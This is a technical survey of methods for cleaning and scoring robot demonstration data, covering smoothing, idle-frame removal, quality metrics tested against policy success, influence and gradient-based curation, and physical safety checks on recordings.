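Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *AXIS*, describe a pipeline that had to handle very uneven data. Volunteers drove a simulated robot arm from their web browsers, with a keyboard, mouse or gamepad, and the resulting dataset has 50,129 episodes of 207 tasks. The pipeline applies four kinds of check:

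- **Structural checks** reject episodes with missing fields, incomplete metadata, corrupted records, or state and action streams of different lengths.
- **Numerical checks** reject infinite or undefined values and other anomalous records.
- **Physical checks** reject episodes in which the robot's state changes by more than a plausible amount between samples.
- **Task checks** reject failed attempts. A program tests whether, say, the bowl really is on the plate, and it runs again on the server, so the pipeline doesn't have to trust the success flag from the volunteer's browser.

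The task check depends on simulation, where the software has the exact position of every object. On a real robot, a person or a vision model has to judge success from video. The other three checks work on any log.

The software then smooths the episodes that pass, because browser control is jittery. It fits a cubic curve to each run of 15 samples (a Savitzky–Golay filter) and interpolates the result to 20 samples a second. It can leave the gripper signal unsmoothed, since smoothing would add half-open positions that the operator never commanded. The processing reduced acceleration by 64% and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) by 81%. But when Zhao and colleagues replayed the demonstrations in the simulator, the success rate fell from 100% for the raw recordings to 91.4% after smoothing and 86.2% after both smoothing and interpolation.

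So about one in seven of the processed demonstrations no longer completed the task. The window is probably part of the reason. The raw recordings in this test have 5 samples a second, so a 15-sample window covers about three seconds, and a cubic curve over that long can't follow a quick correction just before a grasp. In a separate test on 16 simulated tasks, the processed path deviated from the original by 4 cm on average, while a simple gripper has a margin of about a centimetre. Smoothness alone is therefore a doubtful measure of quality.

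After smoothing simulated data, a team can replay it and discard the episodes that fail. Replay on a real robot is rarely practical, so a sensible rule there is to limit how far smoothing may move the hand, perhaps to half a centimetre near a grasp, and keep the raw path where smoothing would exceed that limit. The policy experiments in *AXIS* vary the amount and source of the training data but not the cleaning, so they don't show whether smoother labels made up for the lost accuracy.

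### How idle frames slow a policy or stop it

Operators pause to look, to think or to adjust a headset, and the log records these idle segments as actions. Suppose that a dataset contains many frames with the gripper above a mug. In 70% of them it is descending at 10 cm/s, and in the other 30% the operator is hesitating. The best prediction under squared error is the average,

$$0.7\times10+0.3\times0=7\ \text{cm/s},$$

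so the robot descends at 70% of the demonstrated speed.

A policy that instead samples its actions stops in 30% of its decisions, and after each stop it faces the same choice again because nothing in the scene has changed. If the draws were independent, this would hardly matter, because five stops in a row would occur only 0.24% of the time. The robot gets stuck when stopping once makes stopping again more likely, which happens if the policy's input shows whether the arm is at rest. CogACT2, for example, receives an image from one second earlier along with the current one. In a three-second pause recorded at 15 frames a second, movement follows only the last of 45 idle frames, so the chance of starting to move from rest in that position is 1 in 45 per frame in the data. A policy that always takes the most likely action will therefore never start.

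### Detecting and removing idle segments

The oldest remedy is to delete frames whose recorded action is exactly zero. This misses an operator whose hand trembles slightly, and it doesn't work for absolute positions, where an idle arm has a constant action rather than a zero one. Measuring the range of movement over a short window of frames $W_t$, about a second long, handles both:

$$r_t=\max_j\frac{\max_{k\in W_t}x_{k,j}-\min_{k\in W_t}x_{k,j}}{s_j}$$

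Here $x_{k,j}$ is the value of signal $j$ at frame $k$, and $s_j$ is the typical movement of that signal. The signals should include both the commands and the measured states. If the command moves and the arm doesn't, the cause is a stall, a saturated motor or a joint limit, and the segment needs a different treatment. The procedure is then:

1. Mark a frame as idle if $r_t$ is below a threshold and neither the gripper nor the contact force has changed during the window.
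2. Join neighbouring idle frames into segments, and ignore bursts of movement shorter than about three frames, which are usually noise.
3. Trim the idle segments at both ends of the episode, leaving a margin of about a quarter of a second.
4. Decide for each remaining pause whether to keep it, down-sample it or remove it.

The condition on the gripper is necessary because an arm normally holds still while its fingers close, so a filter that checks only for arm motion would delete the grasp.

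A threshold on the change between neighbouring samples corresponds to a higher speed at a higher sampling rate. AXIS counts a sample as static if no joint varies by more than 0.005. If that is in radians and between neighbouring samples, then at 5 samples a second, an arm with a 0.7 m reach, turning at one joint, can move its hand at 1.75 cm/s and still count as static. At 50 samples a second, the same threshold would discard movement at 17.5 cm/s.

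DROID is the best-documented example of idle filtering. Its operators used a virtual-reality interface that left many idle steps in the recordings, and until September 2025 openpi's public recipe trained on them without a filter by default. Openpi's *make new droid idle filter default* (2025) introduced a default filter that allows at most 7 idle frames in a row and keeps only stretches of at least 16 frames, about a second. The limit is 7 because most DROID policies predict a sequence of actions, carry out the first 8 and then take a new observation. If no pause in the training data is longer than 7 frames, every 8 actions should include some movement, which takes the robot out of a position where it might have got stuck.

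This filter is a list of the frames at which a training example may start. It leaves the recordings intact, so the action sequences keep their original timing and a developer can replace the list without rebuilding the dataset. However, the list is valid for only one version of DROID because another version numbers its frames differently. openpi's guide reports that filtering improved the policies significantly but gives no success rates.

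Daft measured how many idle frames could be removed from 321,344 frames of DROID, or about six hours of data. Trimming only the ends of the episodes dropped 4.0% of the frames, and filtering every frame dropped 11.2%, so nearly two thirds of the idle frames were in the middle of episodes. Some episodes lost far more than the average. In one, the operator waited almost 27 seconds before moving, and trimming removed 76% of the episode.

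More recent pipelines use more than joint data. Liang and colleagues combine speed limits with differences between images, and protect key events from removal. They also cut the return at the end of an episode, when the operator drives the arm back to its starting position, because a policy trained on this movement may start to retreat before the task is complete. Their software detects the return by finding a late turning point after which the hand heads back to where it began.

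### Pauses that belong to the task

A robot handing someone a cup must hold still until the person has gripped it, and one gluing two parts together must hold them until the glue sets. AXIS removes static samples and rebuilds the timeline without them. This is probably harmless for its simulated tabletop tasks, but it would make a robot in a recorded handover appear to let go immediately.

A pause often has a visible reason, such as a hand reaching for the cup, and a test based on image differences will then keep it. Pressing a memory module into its slot involves almost no movement, but the force rises. Deng and colleagues therefore score each sequence by how much both the actions and the forces vary. They down-sample near-stationary pauses, repositioning and waits for a fixture, rather than deleting them, so that the slow parts of the work don't dominate the training data. If idle frames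 make up a share $p$ of the data and each gets a weight $w$, their new share is

$$p'=\frac{wp}{wp+1-p}.$$

With $p=0.3$ and $w=0.1$, the share falls to 4%. The robot above the mug would then move at 96% of the demonstrated speed, and the data would still contain examples of waiting.

Glue drying changes neither the image nor the force, so only the instruction, a caption or a comparison between demonstrations can identify a wait for it to dry. If twenty operators all stop for 28 to 32 seconds at the same step, the pause is almost certainly part of the task, because hesitation varies from person to person. A policy trained on all 450 frames of a 30-second wait still won't learn to wait for 30 seconds unless its input includes a clock or a long enough memory, because the scene looks the same after 2 seconds as after 29. It is better to keep a few frames, label them as waiting and let a timer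 in the robot's software control the duration.

### Actions estimated from human video

Human video has no recorded commands to compare with the motion, so checks can only test whether the estimated hand positions are plausible. In *Open-HumanWAM*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) used such checks to reduce 104,289 hours of egocentric video from five public sources to 50,000 hours.

They test visibility by projecting the estimated 3D position of each wrist into the image. If only one hand is in view, they keep the clip but leave the other hand out of the training loss, so the model doesn't learn from guesses about the unseen hand. They also leave it out of the normalisation statistics. If they recorded an unseen hand as zero in half of all frames, the standard deviation of its movement would be about 29% too low, and the rescaled real movements would be too large. Internet video also contains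 extreme close-ups and hands cut off by the edge of the picture, which they detect from the hand's depth, size and position in the image and filter out. The visibility test still misses some bad labels, because a wrist can project into the picture while a pot hides the fingers.

To check stability, they compare each hand path with a smoothed copy of itself and set limits on acceleration, jerk and the change between neighbouring frames. They check the camera's path separately, since an error in the estimated head movement can corrupt an otherwise good hand track. They remove any frame that exceeds a limit and split the clip in two at that point. A hammer blow can exceed the same limits as a tracking error, so the filter will also remove some fast work.

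The idleness test uses windows of 32 frames, about a second each. Ma and colleagues trim inactive stretches from both ends of a clip, then discard the clip if fewer than 70% of its windows contain movement. A 30-second clip with a 10-second wait in the middle is about 67% active, so they would discard all of it, including 20 seconds of useful work. For tasks with necessary waits, splitting the clip or down-sampling the pause would preserve more of the useful data.

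| Source | Hours before | Hours kept | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanNet (internet video, subset) | 90,275 | 40,744 | 45% |
| EgoSuite-Open100K | 11,194 | 7,082 | 63% |
| Gen-HumanEgo | 1,847 | 1,815 | 98% |
| EgoDex | 829 | 335 | 40% |
| EgoVerse (subset) | 143 | 25 | 17% |

These shares aren't fault rates. The total is exactly 50,000 hours, and Ma and colleagues say the HumanNet figure reflects selection as well as curation.

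The sources also had to agree on what a hand position means. The pipeline expresses every wrist relative to the camera and rotates each source's wrist axes to a common convention. It then converts the distance $d$ between the tips of the thumb and index finger into a gripper opening between 0 and 1, using the distances for a closed hand, $d_0$, and an open one, $d_1$:

$$g=\min\left(1,\ \max\left(0,\ \frac{d-d_0}{d_1-d_0}\right)\right)$$

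As with the mug, a hand holding a 6 cm jar gives a reading of 6 cm however hard it squeezes. Filtering can't add the missing force measurement, so the policy has to learn how hard to squeeze from robot data.

### Giving operators feedback after each episode

Feedback during data collection can help operators avoid faults that would otherwise have to be detected later. Narayanan and colleagues, at Siemens, built a system that reviews each episode as soon as it ends. A vision-language model estimates task progress at 2.5-second intervals, while a separate program checks the log for saturation, jerky motion, gripper switching and stalls, using thresholds taken from expert demonstrations of the same task. A language model then generates feedback for the operator on what went wrong, when, and what to change, such as holding an object by its edge so that the other hand has room to take it.

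Experts judged 28 of 100 recorded episodes to be failures. The system flagged 26 episodes, 24 of them correctly, giving a recall of 86% and a precision of 92%. Most of the failures it missed involved partly hidden objects or small differences in progress. The system took 43 seconds to give feedback, or about 20 when it began the analysis during the episode. A human reviewer took 15 seconds, so the system reduces human work but is slower.

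Three novices then operated a humanoid robot. On a task that involved passing an object between the robot's hands, the novice who received feedback succeeded in 87% of 30 trials, compared with 67% and 53% for the two who received none. Only one person received feedback, so ordinary differences in skill could explain the gap. The measure of success also favours feedback. Narayanan and colleagues counted a trial as successful if their own system detected three errors or fewer, and the feedback coached the operator to avoid those same errors. They haven't yet trained a policy on the recordings to test whether the coached operator's data is better to learn from.

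## Scoring whole demonstrations and testing the score

A demonstration can pass every check described so far and still be bad training data. Suppose an operator carries a bowl towards a plate and opens the gripper halfway. The clocks agree, the gripper signal has the right sign and the arm moves smoothly, but the bowl never reaches the plate. This is a structural error, a smoothly executed but wrong action at a decisive moment, and limits on speed or jerk won't catch it. Developers therefore also give each whole demonstration a quality score, rank the collection and train on the highest-ranked part.

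The easy way to test such a score is to measure how well it detects known defects, usually by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen clean demonstration scores higher than a randomly chosen defective one. A score that separates the two perfectly has an AUROC of 1, guessing gives 0.5, and anything below 0.5 means the score tends to rank defective demonstrations above clean ones. The harder way, which often leads to a different conclusion, is to train a policy on the demonstrations kept after filtering by the score and count how often the robot completes the task.

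### Scores computed from the motion

The scores that take the least computation are statistics of the recording. To measure smoothness, an engineer can average the jerk over an episode or compute the spectral arc length, which is the length of the curve formed by the frequency spectrum of the hand's speed. This curve is longer when the motion contains many small corrections than when it consists of a few decisive strokes.

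Outlier detection starts by summarising each demonstration in a few numbers, such as the mean, spread and maximum of every action dimension. An isolation forest then repeatedly splits the collection at random values of randomly chosen features. An unusual demonstration ends up alone after few splits, so the number of splits serves as its score.

Nearest-neighbour scoring also uses the states, meaning where the arm was and what it held. If $\phi(\tau)$ is the list of summary numbers for demonstration $\tau$, and $N_k(\tau)$ is the set of the $k$ demonstrations most like it, the score is

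$$s(\tau)=-\frac{1}{k}\sum_{\tau'\in N_k(\tau)}\lVert\phi(\tau)-\phi(\tau')\rVert.$$

Bedi (2026), in *Auditing Demonstration Curation Metrics*, compared seven scores of this kind on a simulated task in which an arm picks up an object and carries it to a goal. A scripted controller supplied clean demonstrations, and Bedi damaged 40% of them. One experiment used subtle damage (shaky actions, tremor, a detour or an early cut-off). In the other, the gripper opened while carrying the object. Bedi kept the demonstrations each score ranked highest and trained every policy on exactly 150 of them, so that no score could benefit from keeping more data. Bedi ran each policy 50 times and repeated the training with three random seeds.

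| Training set | AUROC, subtle damage | Task success | AUROC, early release | Task success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean only (ceiling) | – | 72.0% | – | 62.7% |
| Isolation forest | 0.97 | 71.3% | 0.54 | 35.3% |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.87 | – | 0.86 | 48.0% |
| Similarity to the average path | 0.53 | – | 0.76 | 37.3% |
| Smoothness | 0.48 | 70.0% | 0.24 | 27.3% |
| Length | 0.63 | 56.7% | 0.50 | 38.7% |
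| Combined action features | 0.00 | 56.0% | 0.29 | 32.0% |
| Variability of actions | 0.00 | 41.3% | 0.47 | 30.7% |
| No filtering | – | 55.3% | – | 36.0% |

With subtle damage, the isolation forest recovered almost everything that the damage had cost. With early release it was useless, and smoothness ranked the demonstrations that dropped the object above the clean ones. Only nearest-neighbour scoring clearly helped. It recovered

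$$\frac{48.0-36.0}{62.7-36.0}\approx45\%$$

of the loss, although Bedi's text puts the share at a third. Similarity to the average path detected the defect nearly as well and gained about one point.

The percentages are rough. In the subtle experiment, the standard deviation between seeds reached 20 points for one score. The two ceilings differ by nine points even though both come from policies trained on clean demonstrations of the same task, which gives some idea of the noise. The simulator is a toy without realistic contact, all the defects are artificial, and Bedi tested only one task and one type of policy. Bedi also chose the early release because it barely shows in action statistics, so the failure of the action-only scores is partly a result of that choice. It is more informative that the policy recovered so little even when a score could detect the defect.

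### Why noise averages out and mistakes don't

As in the bench-saw example, a policy trained on squared error learns the average of the recorded actions. If $n$ demonstrations of the same action contain independent errors with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$, the error of that average has a standard deviation of $\sigma/\sqrt n$, so a tremor of 2 cm shrinks to 2 mm over 100 demonstrations. But if a share $p$ of the demonstrations contains the same mistake $b$, such as an early release, the average shifts by $pb$ however many demonstrations there are.

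Averaging helps only to a limited extent with a small dataset. The subtle damage in Bedi's test still caused a 17-point drop, perhaps partly because a demonstration that stops halfway isn't random noise.

### When the score measures duration

*What Demonstration Curation Metrics Do to Your Policy* (Bedi, 2026) moved the early-release test to LIBERO, a simulated benchmark with realistic contact. Defective episodes ran to the time limit of 500 steps, while successful ones ended after about 325. Five scores separated the two groups perfectly. After Bedi cut every episode to 324 steps, the isolation forest's AUROC fell from 1.00 to 0.44, so it had only been measuring duration.

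The best detector in this test, which scores how late the gripper opens, had an AUROC of 0.80, but the policy it produced succeeded only 13% of the time. Similarity to the average clean path had an AUROC of 0.64 and produced a policy that succeeded 90% of the time. Of the 80 demonstrations, 64 were defective, and every score kept 60, so even a perfect ranking would have kept 44 defective ones. With nearest-neighbour scoring, success averaged 59% with a standard deviation of 42 points over three seeds, so training worked in some runs and failed almost completely in others. When training is this close to failing, a few demonstrations can decide the outcome, and the order of the seven scores probably wouldn't hold at a lower defect rate.

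Duration also confounds smoothness scores in data from real operators. In *Smoothness Ranks Skill, Not Success*, Bassi (2026) examined 300 successful can-placing demonstrations from robomimic, a public benchmark that grades its operators by skill. Spectral arc length separated better from worse operators with an AUROC of 0.952, but episode length alone reached 0.957 because the worse operators took about twice as long. Among 40 episodes of similar length, the AUROC for spectral arc length fell to 0.628, while that for plain average jerk rose from 0.584 to 0.896. Only seven of those 40 episodes came from worse operators, so the exact values are uncertain, but the same reversal appeared on a second task.

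Skill is also different from success. Bassi scored 3,900 machine-generated attempts at the can task, each 150 steps long, of which 716 succeeded. Spectral arc length was no better than guessing at separating successes from failures (0.454). A newer score, trajectory-envelope distance, did worse (0.376). It measures how far the hand strays from a smoothed copy of its own path. In the failed attempts that Bassi inspected, the hand hovered while the gripper opened and closed, so it stayed very close to the smoothed path. Reaching down and grasping the can requires a large movement, which the score counts as a deviation.

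Bassi then trained policies on the half of the data that each score rated best, with ten seeds each. A random half gave 36.0% success, spectral arc length and jerk each gave 33.2%, and trajectory-envelope distance gave 24.0%. Only the last is clearly worse than random. An earlier five-seed version had seemed to show that selecting data by any of the four tested scores hurt performance, but with more seeds the effect disappeared for two of them. Trajectory-envelope distance was designed for collections without failures, and Bassi rebuilt it from its designers' description rather than using their code.

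A policy trained on only the 716 successful demonstrations succeeded 89.2% of the time. If a collection contains failures, a reliable success check like the one in AXIS is therefore far more useful than a smoothness score.

### Influence functions

Motion scores take no account of what a policy learns from a demonstration. An influence function estimates this directly, as the change in the policy's performance if one demonstration $\xi$ counted slightly more in training. Let $L(\theta)$ be the average training loss and $\ell(\xi;\theta)$ the loss on that demonstration. Adding a small weight $\epsilon$ on $\xi$ moves the best parameters to a point where

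$$\nabla L(\theta)+\epsilon\,\nabla\ell(\xi;\theta)=0.$$

Differentiating with respect to $\epsilon$ at zero gives $H\,\frac{d\theta}{d\epsilon}=-\nabla\ell(\xi;\theta)$, where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of $L$. If $J$ is the policy's expected result, the chain rule then gives the influence:

$$\Psi(\xi)=\frac{dJ}{d\epsilon}=-\nabla J^{\top}H^{-1}\,\nabla\ell(\xi;\theta)$$

Removing one of $n$ demonstrations corresponds to $\epsilon=-1/n$ and should change the result by about $-\Psi(\xi)/n$. A demonstration with negative influence is therefore worth removing.

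Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *CUPID*, estimate $\nabla J$ by running the trained policy 25 to 100 times and scoring each success $+1$ and each failure $-1$. For every action in those runs, they calculate how much each training frame contributed, then add up the contributions, each multiplied by its run's score. The matrix $H$ is far too large to invert for a modern network, so they approximate it with random projections.

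In one CUPID experiment, a real robot arm tucks a recycling bin under a shelf. Two thirds of the demonstrations slide the bin and the rest lift it. For the test, the researchers secretly changed the bin's weight distribution, which made sliding unreliable. The original policy always slid the bin and failed every time. After 25 such runs, CUPID shifted the training data towards lifting, and success rose to between 84% and 88%. A score based on uniform motion shifted the data towards sliding instead, because the lifting demonstrations vary more. However, the return $J$ measures only task success, so a dangerous demonstration that completes the task can have a high influence.

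*Curating Demonstrations using Online Experience* (Chen, Lessing and colleagues, 2025) describes a simpler way to use test runs. The method trains a small classifier to tell states in successful runs from states in failed ones, then discards demonstrations that look like failures. This raised success rates by 15 to 35 percentage points, but it requires both successful and failed runs, so it couldn't have helped with the bin.

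### Agreement with trusted examples

Running a half-trained policy on a robot takes time and can break things. Lee, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Quality over Quantity*, replace the test runs with a small set $V$ of demonstrations that someone has checked. Their method, QoQ, also drops $H$ and compares gradients directly. The gradient of a frame is the direction in which training on it changes the network, so two frames with similar gradients teach similar things. With $g$ for a gradient scaled to length 1, the score of a demonstration with $T$ frames is

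$$S(\tau)=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ \max_{v\in V}\ g_v^{\top}g_t.$$

Taking the maximum means a grasping frame has to match at least one trusted grasping frame, rather than the average of reaching, grasping and placing.

QoQ was tested on 100 successful and 100 failed attempts at the can task, with ten trusted demonstrations. A policy trained on the demonstrations it selected succeeded 99.2% of the time, compared with 76.0% for the best competing method. With a real arm picking up a banana, the success rates were 86.7% and 56.7%. In both tests, Lee and colleagues kept exactly as many demonstrations as there were successes, a number that a developer usually won't know. Still, when Bassi tried four motion scores on the same 200 can episodes, all four gave the failures better scores than the successes.

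QoQ computes all its gradients at one fixed stage of training. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *RoboDrop*, compute them during a short warm-up run and compare each frame only with trusted frames that have a similar instruction and a similar image. For frame $r$ with gradient $g_r$, the score is

$$s_r=\cos\Big(g_r,\ \sum_{j\in N(r)}w_{r,j}\,g_j\Big),$$

where $N(r)$ holds the ten most similar trusted frames and the weights $w_{r,j}$ increase with visual similarity. The score of an episode is the average over its frames.

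Xu and colleagues tested this on four real-robot tasks with 100 demonstrations each, 20 of them by less skilled operators. Without filtering, the policy succeeded in 28 of 80 trials (35%). It succeeded in 51 after the lowest-scoring fifth of demonstrations was removed, and in 54 (67.5%) when a rule chose the cut-off automatically. Three extra successes in 80 trials are too few to show that the automatic rule is better, but the gain over no filtering is large.

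They also compared methods on simulated data in which they had corrupted 10% of the episodes. When the actions themselves were wrong, QoQ found every bad episode and RoboDrop found nearly all of them. When the actions were out of sync with the images, QoQ's AUROC fell to 0.62, while RoboDrop's was 0.96. RoboDrop could therefore help catch clock faults that the earlier timing checks missed. Across the four groups of LIBERO tasks, removing the tenth of episodes that RoboDrop scored lowest raised the success rate from 84.0% to 91.6%, whereas removing a random tenth lowered it slightly to 83.4%.

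### Scoring single moments and whole datasets

A demonstration that contains one fumbled grasp and a good recovery is worth keeping without the fumble. Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *SCIZOR*, score individual frames by progress. They train a network to look at two images from an episode and estimate how much time separates them. If $T$ seconds have really passed and the images look only $\hat T$ seconds apart, the score is

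$$V=T-\hat T.$$

When a gripper misses a cup and backs off, the scene looks much the same after two seconds as it did before, and $V$ is close to 2. A frame's final score is the average of its own value and its episode's mean. Zhang and colleagues remove frames that score above 0.58, along with near-duplicates.

Success rose by 5.4 points on robomimic, by 8.1 on Open X-Embodiment and by 32.9 on real-robot data that mixes a policy's own actions with human corrections. The method also beat random deletion of the same amount of data by an average of 16.1 points. Zhang and colleagues chose their threshold using the first two datasets, so the real-robot result is the fairest test. The method assumes steady progress, so it treats stirring a pot or waiting for it to boil as wasted time. It also estimates progress from images alone, which is probably why it did no better than guessing when Xu and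 colleagues corrupted actions or timing.

At the other extreme, a developer can weight entire datasets. Hejna, Bhateja and colleagues (2024), in *Re-Mix*, did this for 11 datasets from Open X-Embodiment, at a time when experts still chose the proportions by intuition. They first train a reference model on all the data, then train a second model while adjusting the weights $\alpha_k$:

$$\min_\theta\ \max_\alpha\ \sum_k\alpha_k\big[L_k(\theta)-L_k(\theta_{\text{ref}})\big]$$

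Here $L_k$ is the average loss on dataset $k$. A dataset gains weight if comparison with the reference model suggests that the new model can still learn from it. Easy datasets lose weight, as do those that neither model can fit.

Policies trained with these weights succeeded in 80% of trials on real robots, compared with 48% for the experts' weights and 42% for sampling in proportion to size. Each figure comes from six tasks with ten trials each. Re-weighting the scenes within a single, more uniform dataset made no notable difference.

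The method depends heavily on scaling actions the same way across datasets. In a small test, Hejna and colleagues mixed real data with a dataset of purely random actions. When they scaled both to the same mean and spread, the random data received 16% of the weight. When they instead scaled the real data by its minimum and maximum, the random data received 94%.

### Testing a filter before using it

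The evidence supports different scores for different defects:

| Expected defect | Score to try first | Poor choice |
|---|---|---|
| Shaky or noisy actions | Isolation forest on action features | Variability of actions |
| Wrong action at a decisive moment | Nearest neighbours on states, or agreement with trusted examples | Smoothness |
| Actions out of step with images | Agreement with matched trusted examples | Progress between images |
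| A strategy that fails on the robot | Influence estimated from test runs | Preference for uniform motion |

Whichever score a developer picks, the test is the same:

1. Watch a sample of demonstrations and write down which defects they contain.
2. Check how well episode length alone separates good from bad. If it does as well as the score, compare only episodes of similar length.
3. Build training sets of equal size from the demonstrations that the score keeps, from those it rejects and from a random draw.
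4. Train the same policy on each set, for the same number of steps and with several seeds.
5. Compare how often the policies complete the task, and look at each task separately.

Comparing against the random set shows whether filtering by score works better than discarding data at random. The rejected set should also be compared with the kept set, because if the policy performs equally well when trained on either, the score isn't measuring anything that matters to this policy.

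Detecting an improvement in success rate from 40% to 50% takes almost 400 trials per policy by the usual statistical standards (a 5% false-alarm rate and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect), before allowing for differences between seeds. Bassi's ten seeds with 50 trials per evaluation could detect only differences of about five points or more. Twenty trials on a real robot can reveal only a large effect.

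### Cost at pre-training scale

Scoring has become fairly quick. In *Policy-intrinsic Demonstration Curation*, Jeong, Yu and colleagues (2026) measured how long it took to choose useful demonstrations from a pool of 4,500 on one consumer graphics card. QoQ took 13.1 minutes per target task, RoboDrop took 20.5, and DataMIL, which learns to predict performance from the choice of training data, took 505.3. Their own method, PICKER, took 2.1.

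PICKER saves time by never computing a gradient. For a network whose last layer multiplies features $\phi$ by a matrix, the gradient on one frame is $-e\phi^\top$, where $e$ is the demonstrated action minus the predicted one. The agreement between two such gradients is therefore

$$(\phi_j^\top\phi)\,(e_j^\top e),$$

so it is enough to run the policy on both frames and compare features and errors. The formula is exact only for a linear layer, and PICKER uses a scaled version of it as an approximation for other networks.

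One pass over the 4,500 demonstrations took 19.7 minutes. At that rate, the 1.38 million episodes of RoboCap-10k would take about 100 hours on the same card. The 403,000 hours of video behind GR00T 2 would take about 170 days, or less than two days on a hundred cards. A larger model would multiply these times, but a company with the budget for pre-training could also afford the scoring.

Trusted examples are harder to supply. QoQ, RoboDrop and PICKER all measure agreement with checked demonstrations of a target task, but a pre-training corpus has no single target task. Figure's Index averages 373 different tasks per thousand hours, so ten trusted demonstrations of each would mean checking 3,730 recordings.

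The policy test takes the most compute, because comparing a filtered corpus with a random one of equal size requires two full pre-training runs for each seed. Re-Mix trains on the full data twice just to find its weights. The largest test here is SCIZOR's on Open X-Embodiment, where Zhang and colleagues removed 15.8% of the data and trained Octo, a small general-purpose robot model, with two seeds. Success on two simulated tasks rose from about 20% to 28%. Nearly all the other results concern the small datasets used for post-training. They may not apply to pre-training, since Chen and colleagues suggest that mixed-quality data can help there even where it hurts the final policy.

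Developers therefore have to rely on small proxy models, and the evidence for them is mixed. In Agia and colleagues' experiments, data chosen with small single-task policies also improved a much larger VLA during post-training. Hejna and colleagues found their data weights with one type of policy and used them successfully for another. Xu and colleagues scored robomimic data with one VLA and trained a different one on the higher-scoring half, which raised its success rate from 52% to 75%.

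Filtering by jerk gave Bassi no benefit with a standard behaviour-cloning policy, but a clear one with a diffusion policy, which builds up its actions by removing noise step by step (21.2% success, against 11.6% for a random half). Jeong and colleagues also found that when they reran gradient-based methods with a new seed, the selected demonstrations overlapped by only 40% to 55%. In their main comparison, QoQ's selection did slightly worse than a random one. They were looking for helpful demonstrations of other tasks, which is harder than finding broken ones.

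A small proxy can probably identify defects that would hurt any policy, such as a strategy that fails or actions that lag behind the images. It is much less reliable for borderline demonstrations, whose value depends on the model that learns from them. A sensible compromise is to run two different types of proxy on a few hundred hours of data, remove only the demonstrations that both rank lowest, and give less weight to those on which their rankings disagree.

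## Finding unsafe demonstrations and deciding what to do with them

A demonstration can score well on every quality measure and still be unsafe, because a robot can often complete its task while behaving dangerously. In *SafeCasa*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran NVIDIA's GR00T N1.5 policy on six kitchen tasks in simulation, and two people checked 520 of the recordings for drops and collisions. They found 83 unsafe recordings, and in 41 of these the robot completed its task, for example because a dropped object happened to land in the right place. A filter that kept only successes would have left about half of the unsafe recordings in the data.

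### Physical danger and semantic hazards

Physical danger comes from the robot's motion. It includes collisions, excessive force or speed, moving too close to a person and, for a humanoid, losing balance. Software can often detect it from the robot's log and the positions of nearby objects. A semantic hazard comes from the objects and people involved rather than from the motion. For example, pouring a cup of water into an empty pan is harmless, but pouring it into hot oil can start a fire. The arm's log looks the same in both cases, so detecting the hazard requires some understanding of the scene.

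A robot also shouldn't copy everything that a person does safely, because it may move less precisely. Suppose a carpenter guides a board past a bandsaw with bare fingers 3 cm from the blade. If a robot repeats the movement with a random position error of 1 cm (one standard deviation), its hand reaches the blade in about 0.13% of passes, rising to 6.7% if the error is 2 cm. Conversely, reaching into a hot oven is dangerous for a bare hand but may be fine for a metal gripper. Reviewers should therefore judge a demonstration by what would happen if the robot made the movement, rather than by whether the person in the video got hurt.

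### Checking speed, force and distance

Robot safety standards are a sensible source of limits for physical danger. The main one for industrial installations is ISO 10218-2, revised in 2025 and harmonised with EU machinery law in September 2026. IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots* explains that the standard requires a reduced-speed function that holds the robot to at most 250 mm/s. For robots that work without fences, the standard also limits the force and pressure of contact with a person. It distinguishes contact that clamps a body part from contact that only pushes it away. Pressure matters most for sharp edges, and force for broad surfaces such as the side of an arm. The permitted values depend on the part of the body, so an engineer needs the tables in the standard.

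These limits are for factories. ISO (2025) excludes hazards that arise when the public or non-working adults have access. For humanoids and other robots that must balance actively, ISO has only a committee draft. The draft covers only industrial sites and excludes robots whose travel an operator fully controls, which seems to rule out many teleoperated humanoids during data collection. Novanta's *how global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built* describes a three-year process that began in July 2025, so a final version is unlikely before mid-2028. The factory limits can still serve as thresholds for deciding which recordings to inspect. ISO (2016) similarly notes that its earlier specification on collaborative robots doesn't apply outside industry but contains principles that can be useful there.

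A flat limit of 250 mm/s would flag a large share of ordinary demonstrations, because a hand often moves at twice that speed. It makes more sense to apply it only when a person is close. How close depends on how far the person and the robot can travel before the robot stops:

$$d_{\min}=v_h(t_r+t_s)+v_r t_r+\tfrac12 v_r t_s$$

Here $v_h$ and $v_r$ are the speeds of the person and the robot towards each other, $t_r$ is the robot's reaction time, and $t_s$ is its braking time, assuming constant deceleration. For a person walking at 1.6 m/s, a robot hand moving at 0.5 m/s, a reaction time of 0.1 s and a braking time of 0.3 s, the distance is 77 cm. An engineer can flag every frame in which a person is closer than this and the robot hand is moving faster than 250 mm/s.

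Force is harder to check, because a collision can be over before the log records it. If a robot with effective moving mass $m$ hits something that behaves like a spring of stiffness $k$, all of its kinetic energy goes into the spring at the moment of greatest force:

$$\tfrac12 mv^2=\frac{F_{\max}^2}{2k}\quad\Rightarrow\quad F_{\max}=v\sqrt{mk}$$

If the mass is 4 kg and the stiffness is 75 N/mm, an impact at 250 mm/s peaks at 137 N, and one at 500 mm/s peaks at 274 N. The contact lasts $\pi\sqrt{m/k}$, or 23 ms. A log with 15 samples a second has 67 ms between them, so it completely misses about two in three such impacts. The recording software should therefore save the highest force since the previous sample. A wrist sensor also can't detect a blow to the elbow, but a joint torque well above what the motion requires can reveal one.

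For a humanoid, a useful test of balance is the capture point, the place where the robot would have to put its foot to come to rest:

$$x_c=x+v\sqrt{z/g}$$

Here $x$, $v$ and $z$ are the position, horizontal speed and height of the robot's centre of mass, and $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity. At a height of 0.9 m and a speed of 0.5 m/s, the capture point is 15 cm ahead of the centre of mass. A capture point outside the area under the feet is normal when a robot is walking but suspicious when it should be standing at a counter.

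Detecting a drop requires the object's position. Kim and colleagues locate an early release by finding when an object that has risen at least 5 cm starts to fall faster than 10 cm/s. They apply this rule only to recordings already known to be unsafe. On other recordings, it would also flag a robot lowering a cup at 12 cm/s, unless it also checked that the object was moving away from the hand. The rule uses exact positions from a simulator, whereas real footage needs object tracking. Kim and colleagues also found that safety labels computed from trajectories often differed from human labels, partly because some collisions are clear on video but hardly affect the robot's path.

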